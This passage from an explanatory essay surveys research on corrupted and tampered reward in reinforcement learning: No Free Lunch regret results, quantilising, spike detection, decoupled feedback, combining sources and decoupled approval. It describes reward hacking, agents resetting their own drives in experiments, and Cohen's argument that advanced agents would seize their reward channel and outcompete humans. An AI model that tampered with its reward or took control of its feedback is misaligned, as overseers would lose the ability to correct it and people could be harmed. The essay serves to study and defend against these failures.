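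All ten readings may be correct, but they could also come from a house where room 10 has a true reward of 0.1 and room 1 has a true reward of 1. Two faults would then make the worst room look like the best and the best look like the worst. This house has as many good rooms as the first and only two corrupt ones, so it satisfies every assumption. The agent stays in room 10 and collects 0.1 per step, while an agent that knew the true rewards would collect 1. The regret is 0.9 per step, and with 100 rooms it would be 0.99.

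A more suspicious CR agent has the same problem. Suppose its prior makes it distrust a perfect score, so it settles in room 9. In another possible house, room 9 is the one with a true reward of 0.1. Whichever reading the agent prefers, the class contains a house where a corrupt or worthless room has that reading.

The proof for the CR agent places one condition on the prior. In at least one environment of the class, after the agent has seen the reading in every room, it must expect a strictly higher true reward in one room than in any other. Nearly all priors meet this condition, and the exceptions have measure zero among all possible priors. Some very uniform priors may leave the agent with a tie. The proof for the reward-maximiser needs no condition on the prior, but the construction allows only one room with a reading of 1.

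### How much a good prior can do

Worst-case regret may seem an unfair standard for the CR agent, which was designed to do well on average. Suppose its prior gives a 99 percent probability to the house with accurate readings and 1 percent to the house with rooms 1 and 10 swapped. In room 10 it expects 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.991 per step, so its expected regret is only 0.009. No other policy has lower expected regret under that prior. If 1 percent of houses really are swapped, staying in room 10 seems to be the right choice.

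This is a good defence of the CR agent's decisions, but it depends entirely on the prior. Evidence usually corrects a Bayesian agent's poor prior over time, but here both houses would produce exactly the same readings, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds at 99 to 1 even after a million visits. If half of all such houses were swapped, the agent's average regret would be 0.45 per step, and it could never discover the mistake from its rewards.

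A low rate of sensor failure can be a misleading basis for the prior, because the agent doesn't visit states at random. If one sensor among 1,000 states is stuck at 1 and no uncorrupted reading exceeds 0.95, only 0.1 percent of the states are corrupt, yet the state with the highest reading is certain to be the corrupt one. Everitt and colleagues note that in all their examples the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption were randomly distributed.

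A prior that allowed for sensor failure would need information about where and how sensors fail. The theorems show that this information must come from somewhere other than the rewards. Designers sometimes have it, and the theorems don't rule out that it is useful. The constraint in value reinforcement learning also requires such information, since designers must know some states where the sensor is accurate.

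### The message and its meaning

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes a more natural way to misread the evidence than the mirror world. It considers an idealised agent whose observations inform it about its goal. Suppose we send the agent a large reward whenever the house is clean, to indicate that something about the world satisfies us, and leave it to work out what that is. It may conclude that the clean house satisfied us, but it may also conclude that sending the reward did. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the second conclusion. An agent that reaches it has a motive to take control of its own reward.

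Everitt and Hutter restricted the candidate utility functions in advance to exclude the one that depends only on what the sensor shows. That restriction is a choice of prior, and no amount of reward could have ruled the function out.

In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* explains that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food.

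This conclusion depends on much more than the ambiguity of reward. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen identifies six assumptions behind it. One is that a sufficiently advanced agent will be at least as good as people at hypothesizing about how an unknown environment works. Cohen reasons that an agent could hardly outdo a human therapist unless it could form hypotheses about the source of a patient's depression. Another assumption, as paraphrased in Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, is that an advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one at any winnable game. The suboptimal agent here would be the people trying to keep control of the reward.

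Critics dispute whether an agent trained with rewards will seek reward. Cohen accepts that it needn't in some settings. For example, a chess program whose only goal is to win will collect plenty of reward if reward depends only on winning. But Cohen asks them to consider an agent that is constantly given unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to test ideas about where the reward comes from and then act on the best one. Once this worked, it would try the same approach elsewhere. The critics reply that people handle new games by starting with some idea of what counts as success and updating it.

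Cohen's example shows that a capable agent must model the source of its reward. It is less clear that the agent must want the reward for its own sake, because it could instead follow the score to learn what the game's designers count as success. If tampering is impossible during training, an agent that wants reward and one that wants success can earn identical scores, in which case training gives no evidence about which one it has produced.

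The critics also argue that human brains learn by reinforcement, but people don't devote themselves to maximising dopamine. Cohen answers that people are not pure reinforcement learners, because they have innate drives, such as sexual attraction, that appear before any reward could have taught them.

The essay's title refers to Cohen's estimate that there is at least a 39 percent chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe, based on odds deliberately biased towards optimism. For agents run by people who ignore the argument or think any design is safe, Cohen gives a 10 percent chance that every dangerously advanced one will violate at least one of the six assumptions. These figures are personal judgements, and much of the total depends on guesses about laws and their enforcement. The claim that reward is ambiguous between itself and what it stands for is better supported, because it doesn't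 depend on the agent being powerful.

### Choosing at random among good states

An agent can do better with reward alone if it optimises less. Quantilising, which Everitt and colleagues take from Jessica Taylor, means choosing at random from a set of high-scoring options instead of taking the top one. In the simplest version, the agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks at random from the states with an observed reward of at least δ, goes to that state and stays there.

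Suppose δ is 0.55 in the ten-room house. The agent then chooses among the five rooms with readings from 0.6 to 1. If rooms 1 and 10 are swapped, the true rewards of these five rooms are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.62. The expected regret is 0.38 per step, compared with 0.9 for the CR agent in the same house.

The general guarantee follows from the same reasoning. Good states are common, so at least (1 − δ)|S| of the |S| states pass the threshold. At most q of them are corrupt, and in the worst case those have a true reward of 0. The others have a true reward of at least δ, so the long-run regret per step is at most

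1 − δ · (1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|))

A high threshold excludes mediocre states but leaves fewer honest ones to dilute the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives a regret of at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

With one corrupt state in 1,000, the threshold is about 0.968 and at least 32 states pass it. The agent gives up about 3 percent of the reward and has about a 3 percent chance of landing in the corrupt state, so its regret is at most about 0.06. This bound rises to 0.19 when 1 percent of states are corrupt and to 0.53 when 10 percent are.

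Randomness helps here because the corrupt states are not randomly placed. Everitt and colleagues compare using randomness to shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort, which is usually fast but very slow on certain inputs. Shuffling makes those inputs unlikely, however the list was originally arranged.

The agent must also randomise over states, such as which room to be in, rather than over actions. Standard learning algorithms often choose some actions at random, but this would not help a robot in the house where 99 actions lead to the shower and one to the kitchen. If the kitchen has an accurate reading of 0.9 and the shower a false reading of 1, the robot prefers the shower, and nearly every random action leads there too. Its regret is close to 0.9 per step. A quantilising robot chooses randomly between the two rooms, which halves the regret to 0.45.

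Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid with 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. Empty tiles gave 0.1. They compared the quantilising agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state, and with a softmax variant that chooses actions more randomly. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, with the standard deviation over 100 runs for the quantilising agent.

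| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.35 | 0.13 ± 0.27 | 0.05 ± 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 ± 0.43 | 0.62 ± 0.42 | 0.50 ± 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 ± 0.35 | 0.67 ± 0.39 | 0.77 ± 0.32 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agent did far better on average, but its results varied widely between runs, which would matter more than the average to someone who owned a single robot. If the agent chose evenly among the two goal tiles and the one corrupt tile, about two runs in three would earn 0.9 per step and the rest would earn nothing. That would give an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.42, close to what the experiment found.

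With one goal tile, the results fell below the 0.45 that an even choice would give, and at δ = 0.8 the agent was hardly better than softmax. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this grid, because the theorem requires good states to be common and most tiles give only 0.1.

In most tasks an agent can't collect reward by staying still, so it has to choose among policies. Sampling from the highest-scoring policies can fail, because many policies may lead to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues define a version of quantilising that groups policies by the states that supply their reward, but they call it unsuitable for practical use because it requires estimating the value of every fixed policy. They speculate that quantilising would work well for the CoastRunners boat. Circling the lagoon scored only about 20 percent more than winning, so an agent that accepted a score that much lower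 could choose from a wide range of winning policies.

### Looking for spikes

Quantilising leaves the agent ignorant of which states are corrupt. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, show that it can sometimes find out from reward alone, if true rewards change gradually from state to state and corrupt ones stand out. They assume that the designers supply a distance d between any two states, such that

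|Ṙ(x) − Ṙ(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Suppose the true rewards of two states one step apart can differ by at most 1. If their observed rewards differ by 4, at least one of the readings is wrong. To determine which, Mancuso and colleagues measure how badly each state violates this limit, for example by counting the states it conflicts with. They assume that every corrupt state conflicts more with the honest states alone than any honest state does with all states combined.

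The algorithm sorts the states from the worst offender down. It marks each one as corrupt for as long as the state still conflicts with some state that it hasn't marked, and it stops at the first state that doesn't. Under the assumptions, this finds every corrupt state and no others. The agent then replaces each corrupt reading with the lowest true reward that the honest states allow:

lb(x) = max over honest y of [Ṙ(y) − d(x, y)]

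If at least one optimal policy avoids all the corrupt states, an agent that maximises these corrected rewards will have no regret.

The experiments used two five-by-five grids where the true reward rises from 6 at the start to 10 at the goal in the opposite corner. In one grid, the other two corners have a true reward of 6 but a reading of 11. The reading on a neighbouring tile, at distance 1, is 7. The difference of 4 is much larger than the distance, so the conflict is obvious, and the correction recovers the corner's true reward exactly (7 − 1 = 6). A standard learning algorithm went straight to a corrupt corner and collected a true reward of 48 per episode. With the detection step, the algorithm learned the best policy and collected 64, but needed about 1.8 times as many episodes as a learner that saw the true rewards. In the other grid, corrupt tiles also block the way to the goal, so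 the no-regret guarantee doesn't apply, but the method still collected 64 with about twice the data.

Everitt and colleagues rejected the assumption that corruption is always small. Mancuso and colleagues exploit large errors, and their method is weakest where errors are modest or shared. If grease on the lens adds 0.2 to every reading, the differences between rooms stay the same and the algorithm detects nothing. The ranking of rooms also stays the same, so this error does little harm. A fault that inflates the readings on a whole floor, by an amount that grows gradually from the stairs, would also go undetected, and it would send the robot to the wrong floor.

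The designers must also choose a distance that suits the true rewards, which they may not know. Mancuso and colleagues describe their assumptions as a particularly strong prior. As with the good priors discussed earlier, their method works because somebody has given the agent information about what corruption looks like.

### A searched reward and a reset button

Designers might hope to avoid all this by testing many reward functions and keeping one that makes agents behave well. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tried this with artificial drives, loosely modelled on hunger. Each reward had four needs, which an agent could relieve by seeing a new view or by picking up, dropping or toggling an object. If V is the weighted strength of all the needs together, the agent gets

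r_t = V_t − V_{t+1}

at each step, on top of its reward for completing the task. The total over an episode is the strength of the needs at the start minus their strength at the end, so it has a fixed ceiling.

The search covered 240 candidate rewards, half chosen at random and half by an algorithm that concentrates on promising candidates. Metoyer trained agents with each candidate in two small puzzle worlds involving keys, doors and boxes. The reward selected from the algorithm's candidates helped agents learn both tasks. It also helped on a task the search had not used, where agents averaged a success rate of 0.457 over training, compared with 0.004 for agents with only the task reward.

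Metoyer then added a free action that instantly reset all the needs to zero, which gave the agent whatever relief remained. In one of the original puzzle worlds, the average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136. All 20 agents without the reset action solved the task, but only 4 of the 20 with it did. The average with the reset action was also below the 0.286 of agents that had no drives, although those agents used different random seeds and Metoyer had not planned a formal test of that difference.

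Tampering gained the agents very little. They collected 0.637 per episode from their drives, compared with 0.592 without the reset action and a ceiling of 0.640. But after a reset, picking up the key no longer earned any reward for the rest of the episode, because that need never refilled. The agents therefore lost the reward that would have guided them to the solution.

These agents don't seem to have learned to press the reset habitually. Late in training they pressed it on 7.9 percent of steps, less than the 14.3 percent expected from choosing among the seven actions at random. Metoyer therefore treats the collapse in learning, not the number of presses, as the main evidence. In the earlier study, *Satisfied, Not Solving*, a reset action similarly reduced the number of successful runs from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80, and the agents' behaviour stayed close to random. The layouts sampled in that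 study always had a solution that gave more reward than any failed episode could, so an optimal agent would have solved the task.

The result deserves moderate confidence. It comes from a single-author preprint and covers one searched reward, one learning algorithm and one puzzle world with unpenalised resets. In its favour, Metoyer publicly registered the test before running the search, along with a rule for deriving the prediction from the selected reward's weights. Metoyer used the rule to predict a collapse after the search but before any agent had trained with the reset action, and the effect is large. The agents were reward-maximisers, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about CR agents. It does show the limits of choosing a reward by its results, because no environment in the search contained a reset action and so the search could not test how any candidate would perform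 with one. In the earlier study, a penalty of 0.1 per press restored success in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 only 3 of 20 agents could solve the task.

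## The view that several sources should be checked against each other

In the ten-room house, the CR agent settles in the worst room because two faults make that room look like the best. Everitt and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that an agent getting ordinary reward observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so a fault there can corrupt all its evidence about the state. The agent's observations in the kitchen provide no evidence about the shower's reward, so they can't contradict the inflated reading there.

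The robot could do better if it learned about the shower while it was somewhere else. For example, when it is in the kitchen, someone could tell it that standing in the shower is worthless. The water that short-circuits its sensor in the shower cannot distort what it hears in the kitchen.

### Feedback about other states

Decoupled feedback is feedback received in one state about the value of another. To model it, Everitt and colleagues replace the corruption function of a CRMDP with a collection of observed reward functions, one for each state the agent might be in:

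⟨S, A, R, T, Ṙ, {R̂_s}⟩

In state s, the agent receives a pair ⟨s′, R̂_s(s′)⟩, where s′ is a randomly drawn state, possibly s itself, and R̂_s(s′) is the reward the agent observes for s′ from s. If the agent can learn nothing about s′ from s, this value is a blank, written #. The observed reward is corrupt if it is a number that differs from the true reward Ṙ(s′).

An observation graph has an arrow from s to s′ whenever the agent can observe the reward of s′ from s. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state has a single arrow, pointing to itself. With decoupled feedback, arrows might run to the shower from the kitchen, the hall and the bedroom, so the robot can compare what it learns about the shower in each place. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2020) describes a similar graph, in which one step also reveals rewards that the agent could have had elsewhere. Those extra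 observations are accurate samples, whereas Everitt and colleagues use extra observations to detect false ones.

Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt.

| Feedback | Rewards observed from state 1 | Rewards observed from state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0, # | #, 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
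| Decoupled | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | (0, 1) |

In an example with two states, at most one is corrupt. With ordinary reward, the agent observes a reward of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. Both observations may be right, but if state 2 is corrupt, both true rewards could be 0, and if state 1 is corrupt, both could be 1. The agent can rule out only a true reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, because then both states would be corrupt. With decoupled feedback, the agent observes the rewards of both states from each state, and the two sets of observations match. If the true rewards were different from these, both states would be corrupt, so the true rewards must be 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2.

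This reasoning assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state the feedback concerns. It also assumes that at most q states are corrupt and that everything the agent observes in the others is accurate. That is plausible for a sensor fault, since a sensor that gets wet in the shower garbles whatever the robot receives there but not what it receives in the kitchen. It is less plausible for a person who misjudges showers, because they would give the same wrong answer whichever room the robot was in. Everitt and colleagues note that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because their No Free Lunch theorem also applies to decoupled feedback.

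### Outvoting the corrupt states

Theorem 19 in their paper gives a condition under which an agent can learn the true reward of every state. The agent must be able to travel from any state to any other, and for each state s′ at least one of the following must hold:

- The agent can observe the reward of s′ from a safe state, which the designers have made sure is free of corruption.
- The agent can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

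In the first case, the agent believes what it observes in the safe state. In the second, it takes a majority vote. Suppose q is 2 and the robot can learn about the shower from five rooms. At least three of these rooms are free of corruption, and in those the robot observes the shower's true reward, 0. Even if it observes 1 in the other two, the vote is three to two for 0. With only four rooms, the vote could be two to two, and the robot would not know which pair to believe.

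The robot can use the vote to find out which rooms are corrupt, so it doesn't need to know in advance. If it finds that the feedback in the hall and the study was wrong, it has identified both corrupt rooms. It can then believe what it observes from any other room, even about a state it can observe from only one room. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent that excludes corrupt states in this way could manage under slightly weaker conditions than those of the theorem.

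Decoupled feedback would also solve the problem in the ten-room house. If the robot can observe every room's reward from all ten rooms and two rooms are corrupt, it gets at least eight correct reports about each room. It therefore finds that room 10 has a true reward of 0.1 and room 1 a true reward of 1, and moves to room 1.

Theorem 20 extends this to the CR agent in general. Under the same conditions,

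lim (t → ∞) of (1/t) · Reg(M, π_CR, s₀, t) = 0

This kind of regret is called sublinear. Total regret may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

The proof compares the CR agent with a simpler policy, which explores at random until it has learned all the true rewards and then switches to UCRL2, a standard algorithm for acting in an unknown environment. The random exploration loses a limited amount of reward, and UCRL2's regret after t steps grows roughly in proportion to √(t log t). The simpler policy's regret per step therefore falls to zero in every environment in the class. The CR agent maximises expected true reward under its prior, so on average it can't do worse than this policy. If its regret grew in proportion to t in even one environment that the prior allows, it would eventually do worse on average, which is a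 contradiction.

The CR agent's objective is the same as it was with ordinary reward, so the improvement comes entirely from the richer feedback.

### How long the checking takes

Everitt and colleagues also prove that the expected time to learn all the true rewards is at most

4D · |A|^(2D) · |S|³

Here |A| is the number of actions, |S| the number of states and D the diameter, which is the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart, using the best route. With 10 states, 2 actions and a diameter of 5, this gives 4 × 5 × 2¹⁰ × 10³, or about 20 million steps. The figure builds up as follows:

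1. The best route to a given state takes at most 5 steps on average, so it takes no more than 10 steps at least half the time.
2. A robot that picks between two actions at random follows this route for 10 steps with a probability of 1 in 1,024. Each stretch of 10 steps therefore succeeds with a probability of at least 1 in 2,048, and the robot needs at most 20,480 steps on average to reach the state.
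3. Each visit gives feedback about one of the 10 states at random, so the robot needs an average of 10 visits to learn about a particular one. That makes 204,800 steps.
4. There are 100 pairs of a current state and an observed state, which brings the total to 20,480,000.

This upper bound is loose. It adds up the waiting times for the 100 pairs as if the robot collected them one after another, but the robot collects many of them while waiting for others. The bound also assumes that the robot wanders at random. A robot that already knew the best routes would need fewer than 2,000 steps on average, since it would have to visit each state about 29 times and could return to it within about 6 steps. The proof requires only that the time be finite, but the bound grows very quickly with distance. A diameter of 10 would raise it to about 42 billion steps.

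### Stories, evaluators and parents

Everitt and colleagues use the condition to compare several ways of teaching an agent. Ordinary reward satisfies it only if there is no corruption, because the agent observes each state from just one place, and 1 is greater than 2q only when q is 0.

Stories do much better because the agent can hear a story about any describable state in many different places, quite possibly more than 2q. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison have proposed that machines learn values from stories, since news reports, fairy tales, novels and films convey what a culture approves of through the events and outcomes they describe. Everitt and colleagues imagine a corrupt state in which the agent hears only stories about its own greatness. In a majority vote, the stories it hears elsewhere could outnumber these.

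A person can also carefully evaluate a situation from time to time, which is one version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The supervisor can do this when the robot is back in the lab, where its designers can make sure feedback reaches it intact. The lab is then a safe state, and a single evaluation there is enough to establish the value of the shower, no matter how many rooms in the house are corrupt. An agent that learns by watching a person is a borderline case, because it mostly learns about states within a few steps of where it is.

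The condition must hold for every state, which is hard to achieve with occasional evaluations. A supervisor could assess ten rooms in an afternoon, but a full description of a real house would have far too many states to assess one by one. The agent would have to generalise from the states it had reports on to the rest, and Everitt and colleagues leave open what condition would then be sufficient. They also assume that the agent always knows which state it is in. If the fault that corrupts its feedback also makes it mistake the shower for the kitchen, it will attribute the false report to the wrong room.

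They conclude that an agent with several kinds of evidence is likely to be the safest, and they compare it to a person. People learn their values from pleasure and pain, which resemble ordinary reward, but also from watching others, listening to stories and hearing their parents judge situations. A child who enjoys something harmful can therefore learn from a parent or a story that it is bad. The comparison makes the proposal more plausible but doesn't test it, and the theorem's guarantee would fail if parents and stories shared the same mistake.

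### Two sources that disagree

A majority vote needs at least three sources if one of them may be wrong. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies what an agent should believe when it has only two. In the paper's example, Alice says she wants avocado toast, which is healthy, but she nearly always chooses cake. A method that learns from language infers that she prefers toast, while one that learns from choices infers that she prefers cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but sometimes give in to cake. At least one of the methods is confidently wrong, and the agent doesn't know which.

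The usual way to combine two pieces of evidence is to multiply their likelihoods. This works badly when the sources conflict, because every possible reward function is then very improbable according to at least one of them, and the result depends on tiny probabilities that neither source's model was designed to get right. If the agent assumes that each source has normally distributed errors, it averages the two and is as confident in that average when the sources contradict each other as when they agree.

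Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the agent to become less certain when its sources conflict. They treat a reward function as a list of weights on features of the world, such as the number of cakes, and look for a probability distribution over these weights. It should meet four requirements:

- It should allow for errors in individual features. If each source has a few wrong weights, the correct list may take its weight for cake from one source and its weight for toast from the other, so all such mixtures should have some probability.
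- It should include trade-offs between those of the two sources. Suppose Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest, and she can choose between 9 hours for $1, 5 hours for $2, 2 hours for $6 and 1 hour for $9. The agent should consider that she might want one of the middle two, and ask her.
- It should be informative where the sources agree. If both lead a robot to use soap on the dishes, the robot shouldn't have to ask about soap.
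- It should be balanced, so that the behaviour each source recommends is about equally likely.

Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), works with the behaviour that the two reward functions produce instead of averaging their weights. To draw one sample from the distribution, it takes three steps:

1. It picks a random proportion b between 0 and 1.
2. It simulates a set of behaviours, of which a share b comes from an agent that pursues the first reward function and the rest from an agent that pursues the second.
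3. It finds a single reward function that would explain the whole set if one agent had produced it. This step is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to reward.

An agent that pursues the sampled reward function will, on average, produce a mixture of the two original behaviours. If those behaviours earn true rewards of G₁ and G₂, the mixture earns αG₁ + (1 − α)G₂ for some α between 0 and 1, so the agent never does worse than it would by following the worse source. This guarantee depends on the quality of the sources and gives no protection if both send the robot to the shower.

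MIRD doesn't allow for errors in individual features, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues also propose MIRD-IF, a variant that simulates agents pursuing every feature-by-feature mixture of the two reward functions. The table compares both algorithms with five simpler methods. "Strong" means that if both sources lead to the same amount of some feature, such as soap used, every sampled reward function does too. "Medium" requires the sources to agree on behaviour as a whole, and "weak" requires every mixture of their weights to lead to the same behaviour.

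| Method | Informative where sources agree | Allows for errors in single features | Includes trade-offs in between | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two reward functions | Medium | No | No | No |
| Bell curve around their average | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random weighted averages of the two | Medium | No | No | Roughly |
| Random weighted averages of all mixtures | Weak | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
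| All mixtures equally likely | Weak | Yes | No | Yes |
| MIRD | Strong | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No method fully satisfies every requirement, and an experiment in a toy kitchen shows why. The agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but it can't undo any step. It avoids actions that would make it harder to satisfy a reward function it still considers possible. One source gives cake a weight of 3 and toast 0, the other gives cake 0 and toast 3, and both give pasta 1.

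If both weights of 3 are mistakes, Alice wants pasta, so the agent should leave the flour alone. MIRD-IF did this, as did the other methods that allow for errors in single features. But neither source, taken as a whole, would lead the agent to make pasta. If we trust what they agree on, the agent should make dough, which is what MIRD did. The right choice depends on what kind of mistake the sources make, and we can't learn that from the sources themselves.

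In a second test, both sources favoured cake, one with a weight of 1 and the other with about 0.1. Every method led the agent to make cake except the bell curve, which left a probability of about 22 percent that Alice disliked cake. In a third test, one source favoured toast and the other gave cake a much smaller weight, so the agent should have made dough and stopped. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to make the agent follow the larger weight, though they sometimes led it to do nothing.

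These results come from one small kitchen environment with five random seeds. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that MIRD would be hard to scale up, since each sample requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning. They also didn't test how well an agent could use the distribution to choose questions for Alice, although asking her is the obvious way to settle the conflict.

Even accurate sources can leave the latent reward uncertain. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that combining two sources reduces this uncertainty if each can resolve some of it that the other can't. But within a single environment, most kinds of data seem to leave similar uncertainty, so the paper suggests collecting data in several environments.

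An agent can also avoid choosing between candidate rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against every plausible reward that correlates well enough with the true one. A few readings can then be badly wrong, as in the shower example, if the overall correlation is high. Someone still has to decide how high that correlation is, just as someone has to supply q.

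### Learning whom to trust

With many sources, an agent can estimate how reliable each one is. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces this idea to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, who jointly estimated the correct labels and each person's error rates. Suppose three people who are right 60 percent of the time prefer answer A, and two who are right 90 percent of the time prefer answer B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand and the people err independently, the odds are 24 to 1 in favour of B, despite the majority for A.

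Recent work applies this to language models, which developers often train on people's choices between pairs of answers. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that standard methods treat a three-to-two vote the same as a five-to-nothing vote. Their method guesses each annotator's error rates and uses them to estimate which answer in each pair is better. It then uses those estimates to revise the error rates, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much. Pairs on which reliable annotators agree count for more in training. The difference is limited, though, because the formula always gives an evenly split vote more than half the weight of a unanimous one.

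*RE-PO* (2025) estimates reliability in a similar way for the 227 annotators of MultiPref, a collection of such choices. It finds a reliable majority and a smaller group whose choices it gives less weight, a pattern that holds across different starting assumptions and language models. But both methods use annotators' choices to infer what the designers want, so an annotator with unusual but sound judgement can look unreliable. Huang and colleagues describe the hidden preference they estimate as a way to combine conflicting opinions, and don't claim that there is always one correct answer.

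A source that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, provided the agent knows which it is. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, make use of this. Experts compare pairs of trajectories, τ₁ and τ₂, which are recordings of what an agent did. The method learns a reward function R for trajectories and a trust value α_k for each expert k, and assumes that the expert prefers τ₁ with probability

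σ(α_k · (R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)))

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. A positive trust value means that the expert tends to prefer the better trajectory, and a value near zero means that the choices are random. If the value is negative, the expert tends to prefer the worse one, and the method reverses those choices instead of discarding them.

If we reverse the sign of R and of every trust value, all the probabilities stay the same, so we can't tell from the experts' choices whether the learned reward is right or exactly backwards. This is the mirror world problem again. The method resolves it by majority. It starts with zero reward for everything and equal trust in every expert, so the first learning step works like a vote, and later steps reinforce the result.

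Hosseini and colleagues tested this on simulated experts, counting a run as successful if the learned reward's correlation with the true reward was above 0.5. All 200 runs succeeded with three reliable experts and one adversarial expert, who always favoured the worse trajectory, but all 200 failed with one reliable expert and three adversarial ones. They then tried every mix of reliable, random and adversarial experts in a group of ten. The method succeeded in about 99 percent of runs when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones, and in about half when the numbers were equal. Reliable experts didn't have to be a majority of all ten, because random ones don't push the reward in any particular direction.

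The reward's initial values mattered almost as much as the experts. When these were large and random, only 36 percent of runs with three reliable experts and one adversarial one succeeded, because the method began to treat experts as reliable if they happened to agree with those values.

The method also helped in simulated robot tasks. When a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole and one of the four experts was adversarial, the method succeeded about 85 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for an agent trained on the true reward. A method that treats all experts as equally reliable stayed near zero. Another, which filters out suspicious choices, reached about half the new method's success rate, but it was designed for occasional errors, not for an expert who is consistently wrong. In a walking task with two reliable and two random experts, adding an adversarial fifth expert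 gave a score of 533 after 500 comparisons, while adding a third random expert gave 263.

A single trust value per expert can't represent someone who is right about kitchens and wrong about showers. Hosseini and colleagues leave handling such experts for future work, along with using an external anchor to determine whether the reward is inverted. An anchor would serve the same purpose as a safe state in Theorem 19, where one observation the agent can rely on is enough, however many others are corrupt.

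## The view that feedback should be separated from the action it could reward

Decoupled approval leaves false reports in place but changes what an agent learns from them, whereas a majority vote or a trusted source helps the agent find out which reports are false. Ordinarily, a robot that breaks its sensor by stepping into the shower and receives a high score becomes more likely to do it again. With decoupled approval, the score counts towards another action that the robot chose independently, so the robot gains nothing by breaking its sensor. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes the method, proves that it works for one kind of corruption and tests it in a simulated 3D world.

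### Judging one action while carrying out another

Approval is a supervisor's score for an action in a given state that accounts for the action's later consequences. Fetching the vacuum cleaner can earn high approval even though the floor is still dirty. The agent can therefore choose the action with the highest expected approval at each step and ignore all later scores, which is called myopic optimisation.

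Uesato and colleagues model this with a corrupt feedback MDP, which extends the CRMDP by letting the agent ask questions. In state s, the agent asks about an action k, and the supervisor's true approval of it is δ(s, k). The agent also carries out an action a, which leads to a new state s′, and it receives the feedback there. It therefore observes c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where c is the corruption function. If the agent asks about the action it is carrying out, that action can distort its own score, as stepping into the shower can.

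One way to prevent this is for the robot to propose each action in words and wait for a score before it acts. Any tampering then comes too late to affect that score. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) uses the same timing, with the reward arriving after the agent has selected an action but before it carries it out. Uesato and colleagues consider it impractical to have a person in the loop at every step. Their algorithm lets the supervisor answer in their own time:

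1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws an action a from its policy and carries it out.
3. It independently draws a second action k from the same policy and asks the supervisor about it.
4. It observes a score d̃ for k, which may be corrupt.
5. It updates its policy using only k and d̃:

θ ← θ + α · d̃ · ∇ log π(k | s)

Here θ denotes the policy's parameters, α sets the size of the update, and the gradient ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely. If k always equaled a, this would be an ordinary policy gradient algorithm trained on approval. Every question here concerns the agent's current state, so the feedback is less decoupled than in the CRMDP paper, where the agent receives reports about random states.

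### Why the corruption cancels

The proof assumes that corruption is additive and query-independent:

c(s′, k, d) = d + c(s′)

Each state adds a fixed offset c(s′) to whatever score arrives there, and the offset doesn't depend on which action the agent asked about. The expected update, leaving out α, is then

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) · ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

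The first term on the right is the update the agent would make if there were no corruption. The second term splits into two separate averages because the offset depends on a, which the agent drew independently of k. The average gradient is zero, since the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1:

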